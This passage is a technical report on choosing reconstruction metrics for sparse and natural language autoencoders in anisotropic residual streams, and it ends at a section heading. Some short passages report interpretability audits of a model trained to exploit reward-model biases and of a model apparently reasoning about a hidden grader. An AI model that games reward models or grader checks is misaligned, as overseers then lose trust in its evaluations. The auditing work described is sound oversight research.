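# Choosing metrics for activation reconstruction in anisotropic residual streams

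## What is being reconstructed, and what the scores are for

Activation reconstruction is a way to check tools that interpret language models. A tool compresses one of the model's internal states into something a person can inspect, such as a few active concepts or a paragraph of English. A second component rebuilds the state from the compressed version alone, and a score measures how close the result is to the original. Researchers rely on these scores because nobody has ground-truth labels for what a model's internal states mean, whereas the states are numbers and easy to compare. Several scores are in common use, and they can give very different results, most of all in layers with strong anisotropy, where the states are spread unevenly over directions.

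### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer then works on that vector with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

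vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a shared channel that every block reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a probability for every possible next token.

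An activation is the vector that the residual stream holds at one layer for one token. At layer 20, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the first twenty layers have added, stored in a few hundred or few thousand numbers. Interpretability tools try to separate that sum into its parts. The additive design also lets an experimenter swap in rebuilt activations at layer 20 and see how the model's predictions change, because the later layers work only from the activations at that layer.

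### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on OpenAI's models, the encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x and multiplies the result by a matrix E. That gives one number for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. The encoder keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving number by the direction of its feature, adds the results together and puts the offset back:

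z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here z is the compressed description, the columns of D are the feature directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Older SAEs have no fixed k. They set negative numbers to zero and penalize the total size of z, which pushes most features to zero. Dictionaries are large, but each description uses only a few of their features. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

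The training objective is the squared distance between x and x̂, which doesn't measure whether the features are readable. People name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) notes that unreadable directions would satisfy the loss just as well. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active feature could reconstruct every activation perfectly by reserving a direction for each, but nobody would learn anything from it.

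### Rebuilding an activation from text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary prose instead of a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study, called the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces one token's starting vector in that prompt. The verbalizer then generates an explanation of four or five short passages.

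The copy that rebuilds the activation is called the reconstructor. If the activation came from layer 20, the reconstructor consists of only the first 20 layers. It processes the explanation inside a second fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns its layer-20 activation at the final token into the reconstruction. It is not given the original text or activation, so whatever it recovers must have come through the explanation.

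Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize many text snippets, with instructions to imagine what a model would attend to when predicting the next token, and fine-tuned both copies on pairs of summary and activation. This warm start typically gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. They then trained the two copies jointly. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce the squared error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative squared error as its reward and a penalty for straying too far from its initial writing style. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The model card of *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, lists an FVE of 0.752.

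As with SAEs, nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though FVE went up.

One detail of the recipe matters for reading the scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length one before computing errors, so their FVE concerns the direction of the activation and not its length. If the reconstruction has length one as well, the squared error reduces to

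‖x − x̂‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, x̂)

and minimizing squared error is the same thing as maximizing cosine similarity. That is presumably why *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the NLA objective with a cosine where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write a squared distance. Slava Chalnev, who arrived at a similar method independently in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, trained on cosine similarity directly and conceded in the discussion underneath that this throws away magnitude. Gao and colleagues also rescale their activations to length one. Others score raw activations, and a number from one camp is not comparable with a number from the other.

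### Four basic scores

**Cosine similarity** is the dot product of the two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(x, x̂) = (x · x̂) / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

The cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Papers usually report the average over many tokens. Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so a reconstruction ten times too long gets the same score as one of the right length in the same direction.

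**Mean squared error** (MSE) is the average squared distance:

MSE = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² over tokens

Squared error reflects differences in length, but it isn't adjusted for the typical size of a layer's activations. A squared error of 5 is negligible in a layer where the squared length of a typical activation is 10,000, and close to total failure in one where it is 6.

**Fraction of variance explained** supplies the missing scale by comparing the error with that of a trivial guess, the mean activation x̄:

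FVE = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Both sums run over all the tokens in the test set, and the result is negative when the reconstructions are worse than the guess. Some papers use the same name with a different denominator. FVE accounts for the size of a variation but not its meaning, so a large variation that carries little meaning counts for more than a small, meaningful one.

**Downstream loss** takes a different route and tests the reconstruction inside the model. The experimenter runs the model on some text, replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, lets the remaining layers finish, and measures the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, express the result as loss recovered:

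loss recovered = (L(zero) − L(rebuilt)) / (L(zero) − L(original))

L(original) is the loss of the untouched model, L(rebuilt) is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L(zero) is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged. The score does not cover anything in the activation that the model does not need to predict the next token of the test text.

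These omissions can change the conclusion about whether a reconstruction is good. The model card *qwen2.5 7b nla affect av* describes a half-trained NLA that one developer tested on 200 fresh snippets of web text. Its mean cosine similarity of 0.66 suggests partial success, but its FVE was only 0.04, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so on that measure it was barely better than predicting the average. Explained variance and downstream loss can also rank reconstructions differently. *ReSAE* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with a variant that explains less of the variance but better preserved the model's predictions when reconstructions replaced several layers at once.

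### Accepting a tool, comparing layers, trusting an explanation

Which omission matters depends on what the score is for, and people use the same few numbers for quite different jobs.

Reconstruction scores are most often used to decide whether to accept a tool. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), a study of how activations correlate over the course of a text, reports explained variance for each layer and concludes that the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect but good enough for its features to stand in for the activations. Explained variance is an average, so using it this way is reasonable as long as the experiment doesn't depend on the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

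A high score is weaker evidence that one acceptable tool is better than another. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs and evaluated them in eight ways. SAEs with a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, the usual measure, did not reliably do better on practical tasks, and the architecture that was best at separating independent concepts did slightly worse on the usual scores. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off "necessary but not sufficient". Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar within single training runs. They tested whether NLA explanations revealed the period in which a book was written, or a plausible technique for a maths problem that the model was solving silently. Both abilities improved early in training and then declined while the reconstruction reward kept rising, so someone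 choosing a checkpoint by reconstruction alone would have picked a worse one for those purposes.

Comparing layers also requires a given score to indicate the same quality at each layer, and often it doesn't. Each layer has its own floor, which is the score an uninformative reconstruction gets there. A cosine similarity of 0.9 is impressive at a layer whose floor is 0.1, but at a layer whose floor is 0.9, an uninformative reconstruction scores just as well.

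Even a perfectly calibrated score would measure only how much of a layer's activation was reconstructed, not whether the layer held the relevant information in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered this limit when they audited a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. An NLA attached just before the model's midpoint produced explanations that mentioned reward models. NLAs attached two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often named the individual biases. Scores can also mislead in comparisons between models. The team's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than their two NLAs for smaller Claude models, but did best on four of five tests of what the explanations reveal. They caution that differences between the models make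 this result hard to interpret.

Deciding whether to trust a single explanation is the most demanding use of a score, and NLAs have made it a practical one. Bazzani and Mossing describe how NLAs are used in audits before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, researchers used NLA explanations to find cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own output mentioned. An auditor who reads such an explanation wants to know whether that particular one is right. The round trip seems to offer an answer, since it produces what *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) calls "a number attached to every explanation".

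An average over a test set cannot do this job, however high it is. FVE in its basic form is not even defined for a single activation, because it is a ratio of two sums over many activations. Šekrst and Geld raise a deeper objection. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contained enough information to pick out the activation, but a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that started from deliberately false descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, which gives the objection some experimental support.

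### Saturation and discrimination

Suppose a model processes an article about French railways, and two tools each reconstruct its activation at the word "Lyon". One reconstruction preserves nearly everything the model had computed about the passage. The other is a fixed vector, the same for every token of every text. In some layers, both have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original activation.

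A score like this is saturated, meaning it stays near its maximum for both good and bad reconstructions. The example is only mildly exaggerated. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside one dominant direction.

Users need a score that discriminates, meaning that it ranks good reconstructions above bad ones. Saturation usually makes a score worse at this, but a saturated score can still discriminate. If every good reconstruction at some layer scored above 0.9990 and every bad one below 0.9985, the score would look useless on a chart, but anyone who knew the threshold for that layer could separate them perfectly. A score that ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 can look far more informative, yet fail completely if good and bad reconstructions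 are scattered over the same range. Testing whether a score discriminates requires reconstructions whose quality is known in advance.

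## First step: measure how uneven the layer's activations are

Whether a score saturates depends on the layer's geometry, which you can measure without any reconstructions, using a few tens of thousands of activations and some linear algebra. Papers tend to use the word "anisotropy" for three different conditions. The activations may share a large offset, so that they all point roughly the same way. A few tokens ("huge tokens") may have activations a hundred times longer than the rest. Or the activations of many ordinary tokens may differ mainly along one dominant direction. An offset inflates cosine similarity, while huge tokens and a dominant direction inflate variance scores.

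### Telling the three apart

Three invented layers illustrate why one number is not enough. Each has 1,000 dimensions, and each token contributes content of its own, a vector of length 10 in a random direction. The layers differ in what they add along one fixed direction:

- The offset layer adds 30 to every token.
- The huge-token layer adds 1,000 to one token in a hundred and nothing to the others.
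- The dominant-direction layer adds 30 to half of the tokens and subtracts 30 from the other half.

| Invented layer | Mean's share of squared length | Average cosine of random pairs | Longest activation ÷ median | PC1's share of variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 90% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Huge tokens | 1% | 0.00 | 100 | 99% | 1.02 |
| Dominant direction | 0% | 0.00 | 1 | 90% | 1.2 |

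The average cosine reveals the unevenness in the offset layer but not in the other two. PC1, the direction along which the centred activations vary most, has a very high share of the variance in both of those, but they can be distinguished by their activation lengths. Deleting the one percent of huge tokens lowers PC1's share to 0.1% in the layer that contains them, whereas no small deletion would lower it substantially in the dominant-direction layer. Real layers usually mix these conditions, so all five numbers are worth computing.

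### Computing the diagnostics

**The offset.** The mean's share of squared length is

offset share = ‖x̄‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²)

The denominator equals ‖x̄‖² plus the average squared distance from the mean, so the ratio ranges from 0, when the activations average to zero, to 1, when they are all identical.

The average cosine similarity between random pairs of activations measures nearly the same thing. It equals the squared length of the mean after every activation is rescaled to length one, so the two numbers agree if all activations already have the same length. They differ when lengths vary, because a few tokens with very large activations can shift the mean a lot but count the same as any other token in the average cosine.

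The two activations in each pair should come from different texts. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* found that activations within one text stay correlated over long stretches, especially in deeper layers, and those correlations would be mistaken for an offset.

If the activations were perfectly even, the average cosine would be 0. Single pairs would scatter around that value by about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. This is 0.25 for 16 dimensions, but only 0.016 for the 4,096 of Llama-3.1-8B. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) simulated this baseline in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* and found typical transformer layers far above it. In a modern model, even an average cosine of 0.1 is clear evidence of an offset.

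Plotting the distribution of ‖x‖ over all tokens on a logarithmic axis shows how much activation lengths vary. Useful summaries are the median, the maximum and the share of tokens whose ‖x‖ is more than ten times the median. Fixed thresholds do not carry over between layers, since typical lengths grow with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this growth for the Pythia models over 10 million tokens.

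**The dominant direction.** Subtract the mean, compute the covariance matrix and take its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances along the principal components. Then

PC1's share = λ₁ / Σλ

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio is the effective number of directions that hold the variance. It equals k if k directions hold equal variance and the others hold none. It is most useful when PC1's share is moderate. For example, if five directions hold 20% of the variance each, PC1's share is unremarkable, but the participation ratio is only 5. Once PC1 has 97% of the variance, the ratio is at most about 1.06 and adds no useful information beyond that share.

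Some papers measure anisotropy without subtracting the mean. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines it as the top direction's share of the total squared length. The invented offset layer scores 90% on this measure and 0.1% on the centred version, so the two measures should never appear in the same column.

**Which tokens to include.** Every measurement should be run three times: on all tokens except padding, then without the first position and any special tokens (such as the beginning-of-text marker), and then without the tokens above the length cutoff. The mean and PC1 should be recomputed each time. In the huge-token layer, the one percent of huge tokens moves the mean by 10 along their direction. If you delete them but keep the old mean, every ordinary token will be displaced to the same side of it, and that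 direction will still seem to hold half of the variance.

Delisle and Tan estimated PC1 from 50,000 activations and did the eigendecomposition in double precision, a sensible precaution when some values are thousands of times larger than others.

### The common offset

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made the random-pair cosine a standard diagnostic. The study covered three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, running them on sentences from sentence-similarity benchmarks and sampling 1,000 word occurrences at each layer. In GPT-2, the average cosine was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12, the last layer, where even unrelated words have nearly parallel vectors. The average was also generally higher in the later layers of ELMo and BERT, though in BERT it peaked one layer before the last.

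Ethayarajh described the activations as filling a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that this picture is misleading, because the offset can sit in a handful of dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension,

contribution of dimension i = xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

so one can average each term over random pairs and see where the total comes from. They did this for 500,000 pairs drawn from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, one dimension out of 768 contributed 76% of the average cosine, and three contributed 97%. In two layers of XLNet, another model of that generation, a single dimension contributed more than 99%. The corresponding dimension in XLNet's last layer had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean close to zero and a standard deviation below 1.

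A large constant in one dimension raises every cosine by about the same amount, so the other dimensions still determine which pairs look more similar. If that dimension also varies a lot, it determines this itself. To separate the two cases, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top dimensions and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82% of the variation in the old ones after one dimension was deleted, but only 23% after three. In layer 11 of BERT, deleting a single dimension reduced this to 5%. At the embedding layer, deletions hardly mattered in three of the four transformers. So the late layers of these models had an offset and very high variance in the same few dimensions. The per-dimension breakdown takes very little compute and is worth adding to the diagnostics wherever the average cosine is high.

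The cause of the offset is less settled. One older explanation is that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare words in the same direction, which makes the whole space drift. Godey and colleagues tested this explanation on models that read characters or bytes and so have few or no rare tokens. These models also had offsets, and those that worked purely on characters or bytes seemed to have larger ones. Every layer of the speech models they examined had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most convolutional image networks, which contain no attention, had values near zero.

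That pattern suggests that attention may be the cause. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token it can look at, and the dot products between them determine how it divides its attention. Its attention can be sharp, meaning concentrated on a few tokens, only if some of these products are much larger than the others. In saved checkpoints from BERT's training, Godey and colleagues found that the average query and average key of almost every head became aligned, in either the same direction or opposite ones, as attention grew sharper. Adding an artificial offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer block also sharpened its attention. They concede that this evidence is correlational, and they did not show that sharp attention requires an offset.

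They also report that in some models the average cosine at a layer does not track the length of the mean activation. The average cosine is the squared length of the mean of the *rescaled* activations, so any mismatch must come from differences in length between tokens or between layers. The offset share removes the differences between layers by dividing by the typical squared length.

### Huge tokens and their origin

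*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the enormous lengths to a few entries of the vector. The paper uses "activation" to mean a single entry, not the whole vector, and calls an entry massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. An ordinary activation vector in that model has a length of roughly 20, and one with massive entries has a length of about 3,000.

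These entries always appear in the same dimensions, two of them in LLaMA2-7B. Models differ in which tokens carry them:

- In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token does.
- In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break does too.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, so do other punctuation marks and words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

The massive values barely depend on the text. Sun and colleagues replaced these entries in LLaMA2-7B with their averages over 100 texts, and the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. When they set the same entries to zero, the perplexity became too large to compute. The model therefore needs these entries, but most of the length of a huge token is a constant that carries almost no information about the passage.

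Timkey and van Schijndel seem to have found the opposite, since zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had comparatively little effect on predictions. But they tested older models and only the last four layers, after which few layers remain to use the constant. Sun and colleagues intervened at layer 2, where the massive entries first appear.

The model uses the constant for attention. An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. When none is, the head puts most of its weight on an uninformative token, called an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that the sinks are the tokens with massive entries. A head copies almost no information from a sink, so according to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, the head effectively does nothing. When Sun and colleagues trained models with an extra learned key and value in each head for this purpose,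 the models did not develop massive entries.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the massive entries one step further back, to a single dimension in the input of one feed-forward block. The dimension is fixed for each model. If a token's value there is high enough (in some models, low enough), the block's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its last matrix, and those columns have large values in exactly the dimensions where massive entries appear. The change is abrupt, which fits Sun and colleagues' observation that the entries emerge within a single layer instead of building up.

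One huge token is enough to dominate a text's activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a lower bound on the top direction's share of the total squared length, without centring:

top direction's share ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

Here c is the squared length of the first token's activation divided by the combined squared length of all the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with the first token's activation. In a text of 1,000 tokens whose first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, c is about 10, so one direction has at least 91% of the total squared length, even if all the other activations are at right angles to it. In a text of 100 tokens with the same ratio of lengths, that share is at least 99%.

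Their experiments support a causal reading. When they removed what the first feed-forward block in LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token, that token's activation stayed within twice the length of the others, attention sinks did not form, and the squared length remained spread over more directions. In some models, several blocks write massive entries, so more than one block's contribution has to be removed. In Gemma 7B, the first token's activation ends up longer than the others because all activations start out long and those of the other tokens shrink.

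### Why only some layers have a dominant PC1

The effect lasts because the residual stream is additive. One early block writes the massive entries and no later block overwrites them, so they stay nearly the same size through the middle of the network, from layer 2 to layer 30 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B. Towards the end, the other tokens' activations grow and the massive entries start to shrink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the start of the effect somewhere in the first fifth of the layers and its decline in about the last 15%, where the ratio between the first token's activation and the others falls from over 1,000 to under 10.

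PC1's share follows the same pattern. Delisle and Tan measured it at every layer of Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers numbered from 0. The share is 5% at the embedding, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It then stays above 87% until layer 8 and drops to 45% at layer 10. In untrained copies of the model it stays at about 4–5%, so the effect requires training. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at layer 23, the last.

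Activations do not always become more even by the last layer. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share goes back up to 64% at the last layer, then falls to 6% after the final normalization. A last-layer figure is therefore of little use without the exact point of measurement.

Models also differ in how much of PC1's dominance comes from the first token. Delisle and Tan refitted PC1 on different sets of tokens, using the middle layer of each model and Wikipedia paragraphs of up to 128 tokens:

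| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |

Leaving out the first position of each text solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B but barely helps in the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B. The activation lengths suggest that these models also have very long activations later in the text, which is a simpler explanation than a dominant direction running through all their tokens. First positions make up about 1.3% of the tokens in data like this. Tokens with very long activations make up a similar share in GPT-2 (1.4%), but 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, so some of them in these two models must come after the first position.

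Filtering by length catches the huge activations wherever they occur. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, a related model, Delisle and Tan dropped the 0.8% of activations longer than five times the median, and PC1's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of ten and twenty times the median removed the same share of tokens, which indicates a wide gap between huge and ordinary activations. At layer 30 the gap was narrower. A cutoff of ten times the median still worked, but twenty removed nothing and left PC1 at 75%, so looking at the distribution of lengths is safer than trusting a fixed multiple.

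For Qwen-2.5-7B itself, the answer is less clear. Delisle and Tan's reconstruction errors for tokens below a cutoff of ten imply that PC1 still accounts for about 95% of the squared distance from the mean. However, they used the mean of all tokens, which the tokens above the cutoff had shifted, so some of the 95% may be an artefact. Only a refit on the tokens below the cutoff would show how much.

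Subtracting the mean does not remove PC1, even when the two point in nearly the same direction. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, the cosine between PC1 and the mean activation is 0.95, and an activation's position along PC1 correlates almost perfectly with its length. Tokens with huge activations shift both the mean and PC1 towards the direction of those activations. Subtracting the mean moves every activation by the same amount, so the huge ones remain as far from the rest as before.

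Three details of the set-up can change the result more than the choice of model does:

- **The beginning-of-text marker.** Without this marker, Llama-3.1-8B still has a PC1 share of 91% after the first position is gone, against 3% with it. Gemma-2-2B reacts the other way: without the marker, PC1 has only 9% of the variance to begin with.
- **Padding.** Excluding array position zero took Gemma-2-2B only from 77% to 67%, and in a run with longer texts it changed nothing at all. Most likely, padding at the start of the shorter texts had moved the marker to a later position. Excluding special tokens by identity avoids the problem.
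- **Text length.** At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% in chunks of 128 tokens, 67% in chunks of 512 and 33% in chunks of 2,049. Longer chunks contain more ordinary tokens for each huge one near the start.

The diagnostics should therefore use the same tokenization, text length and exclusions as the reconstruction scores they are meant to explain. With that caution, the published measurements suggest what to expect at each depth:

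| Depth | Common offset | Huge tokens | PC1's share, all tokens | How far models differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (first fifth) | Often clear already: average cosine about 0.6 in GPT-2 from layer 2 | Absent at first, then appear within one layer | 5–21% before the jump, often above 90% after it | Onset at the first layer in LLaMA3 8B, at layer 5 in Pythia 410M |
| Middle | Moderate to high; still about 0.6 in GPT-2 at layer 8 | Present, at nearly constant size | 70–99.9% | Without the first position, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B |
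| Final | Often the highest: almost 1 in GPT-2 | Fading relative to the other tokens | Usually lower, but unpredictable | 11% in Pythia-1.4B, 64% in Pythia-160M before the final normalization |

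## Second step: prepare reconstructions known to be good or poisoned

To test whether a score can tell good reconstructions from bad ones, we can make both from real activations, with the bad ones flawed in a known way, and check whether the score ranks them correctly. A tool's ordinary output can't be used for this test because nobody knows how good that output is.

In this report, a poisoned reconstruction is one that carries a known error, either because somebody put it there on purpose or because the reconstruction comes from false text. The term has no settled technical meaning for reconstructions, and this use differs from the one in computer security, where poisoning usually means tampering with a model's training data. The label describes only the reconstruction's origin, and some poisoned reconstructions are harmless for some purposes.

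### The graded set

The test needs more than one kind of bad reconstruction, because a metric that scores random vectors poorly may still score an activation from the wrong text well. In the recipes below, x is the original activation, x̄ is the layer mean and y is an activation from another text. The recipes are ordered roughly from good to bad.

| Member | Recipe | Failure it imitates |
|---|---|---|
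| Original activation | x | None |
| Best available reconstruction | Output of the strongest tool for this layer | Ordinary imperfection |
| Blend with the mean | x̄ + t(x − x̄), with t between 0 and 1 | Content that fades evenly |
| One fact flipped | Edit one claim in the description, then reconstruct | A wrong detail in a good explanation |
| Noise | x + su, where u has length one and points along high- or low-variance directions | A misjudged dominant component, or damaged detail |
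| Wrong length | 2x or x/2 | A tool trained on directions only |
| Another text's description | Describe y, then reconstruct from that description | An explanation of the wrong passage |
| Another text's activation | y | A realistic vector with the wrong content |
| Random vector | A random draw, rescaled to the length of x | Output unrelated to any text |
| Layer mean | x̄ | A tool that learned only what all tokens share |

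**The layer mean** is the first poisoned reconstruction to make, because a useful score has to rank real reconstructions above it. A vector of zeros would be a worse choice because it has no direction, so its cosine similarity is undefined. Gao and colleagues also point out that zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so badly that even very poor reconstructions look good by comparison.

**Random vectors** are easy to get wrong. The obvious method draws every entry independently from the same normal distribution, which spreads the vector evenly over all directions. Stefan, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared such draws with draws that have the mean and covariance of real activations. Pushing an activation in an evenly drawn direction changed GPT-2's predictions much less, so Stefan rejected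 even draws as a baseline. The better recipe is

r = x̄ + C^(1/2) g

where C is the covariance matrix and g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Rescale r to the length of x afterwards.

This method works badly when the fit includes huge tokens. In the invented huge-token layer, a normal distribution fitted to all tokens has a standard deviation of about 100 along the direction of the huge ones, so most draws land tens or hundreds of units from zero, where the layer has no real tokens. Fitting the mean and covariance to only the ordinary tokens avoids this.

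**Another text's activation** is realistic but belongs to the wrong text. It has to come from a different document. Dingeto first used the next row of the dataset as a mismatched control for some probes (simple classifiers that read facts from activations). The control scored 0.163, above chance, because neighbouring rows were often two positions in one document. Shifting by half the dataset brought it back to chance. A harder version uses a y with the same token as x, such as "Lyon" from an article about football when x is "Lyon" from an article about railways.

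Using **another text's description** includes the reconstructor in the test. For an NLA, the verbalizer describes y and the reconstructor turns that description into a vector. For an SAE, the decoder receives the features of y. Good and bad cases then come from the same component and share its systematic errors, such as staying too close to the mean. A real activation would not have these errors.

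*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* uses this poison to set a scale for all the others. It measures damage as the angle by which an edit moves the reconstruction, divided by the angle to a reconstruction from another conversation's description. An edit with a damage of 1 is therefore as bad as using the other conversation's description. The scale is only relative, because two descriptions by the same verbalizer share a format and may share a few true claims.

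**A wrong length** matters because NLAs trained on activations of length one discard the original length, so anyone who puts an NLA's output back into the model has to choose one. Whether doubling x is a fault depends on the use. The next block of a modern transformer rescales its input, so it receives nearly the same thing either way, but what later blocks add will be half as large relative to the doubled vector.

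**Noise** along chosen directions seems to have no standard recipe. A reasonable approach is to take the principal components from the diagnostics, draw u at random from either the few with the most variance or the many with the least, and use the same noise length s for both. Noise along high-variance components imitates a tool that gets the size of a token's huge activation wrong, while noise along low-variance components imitates one that gets PC1 right but the details wrong, much like the SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B.

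It helps to use several noise sizes, because small errors may not affect the model's predictions. When Stefan rotated real activations near the start of GPT-2 in random directions, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°.

### Flipping one fact

The flipped fact is the hardest poison to make well. To create one, you choose a claim that the source text confirms, change only that claim, and run the reconstructor on both versions. Confirming the claim first matters because NLA explanations contain many false claims, and flipping one of those usually gives two false descriptions instead of a good one and a bad one.

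Language models usually do the editing, and they tend to change too much. Dingeto checked how often two models flipped a single claim and left everything else intact. One did so in 68.4% of its edits and the other in 99.3%. Most of the failed edits also rewrote the text around the claim. These extra changes made the reconstructions look about seven times more sensitive to individual facts than they were.

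*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a stricter procedure for short accounts of a conversation. A language model changes one or two claims, for example by turning a Python function into a JavaScript one, and keeps the length within about 20% of the original. Placeholders prevent it from changing any quotations. An edited account stays in the set only if its new content words are absent from the conversation, a judge model finds it fluent, and the judge prefers the original account regardless of which comes first.

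Even these edits left traces. A judge model given the transcript of an unrelated conversation still picked the true account over the edited ones in about 60% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Reconstruction scores need the same check, which is to score the original and the flipped reconstruction against an unrelated activation. If the original still scores higher, part of its advantage has nothing to do with the fact.

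Each flip also needs a matching paraphrase that changes at least as many words but no facts. If the paraphrase lowers the score as much as the flip does, the score is responding to wording. Mechanical word swaps are a poor substitute for either, as the same study found in a series of failed attempts. Replacement words that were plausible under the verbalizer could also be true of the conversation. Words taken from other conversations could be ungrammatical, and even when matched for part of speech, they could be synonyms of the words they replaced.

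The activation may also not contain the fact. Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts from Qwen2.5-7B about a third as accurately as the general topic. If the model never stored the fact at that position, a score that doesn't change with the flip is correct.

Dingeto avoids this uncertainty with small models trained on template stories. Each story names a person, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a token between the object and the activity, so it cannot contain the ending, and flipping the ending is a negative control. The person, place and object are better candidates for a real test, provided a probe can read them from the activation.

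A good positive control is an edit that has been shown to change the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of a line of verse, where the model seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit". In the explanation, they changed every rabbit to a mouse, every carrot to cheese and "habit" to "house". They then reconstructed activations from both versions, scaled the difference and added it to the model's activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match the edit. Missing an edit of this kind is therefore stronger evidence against a score than missing a change to a single date.

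### The good end of the set

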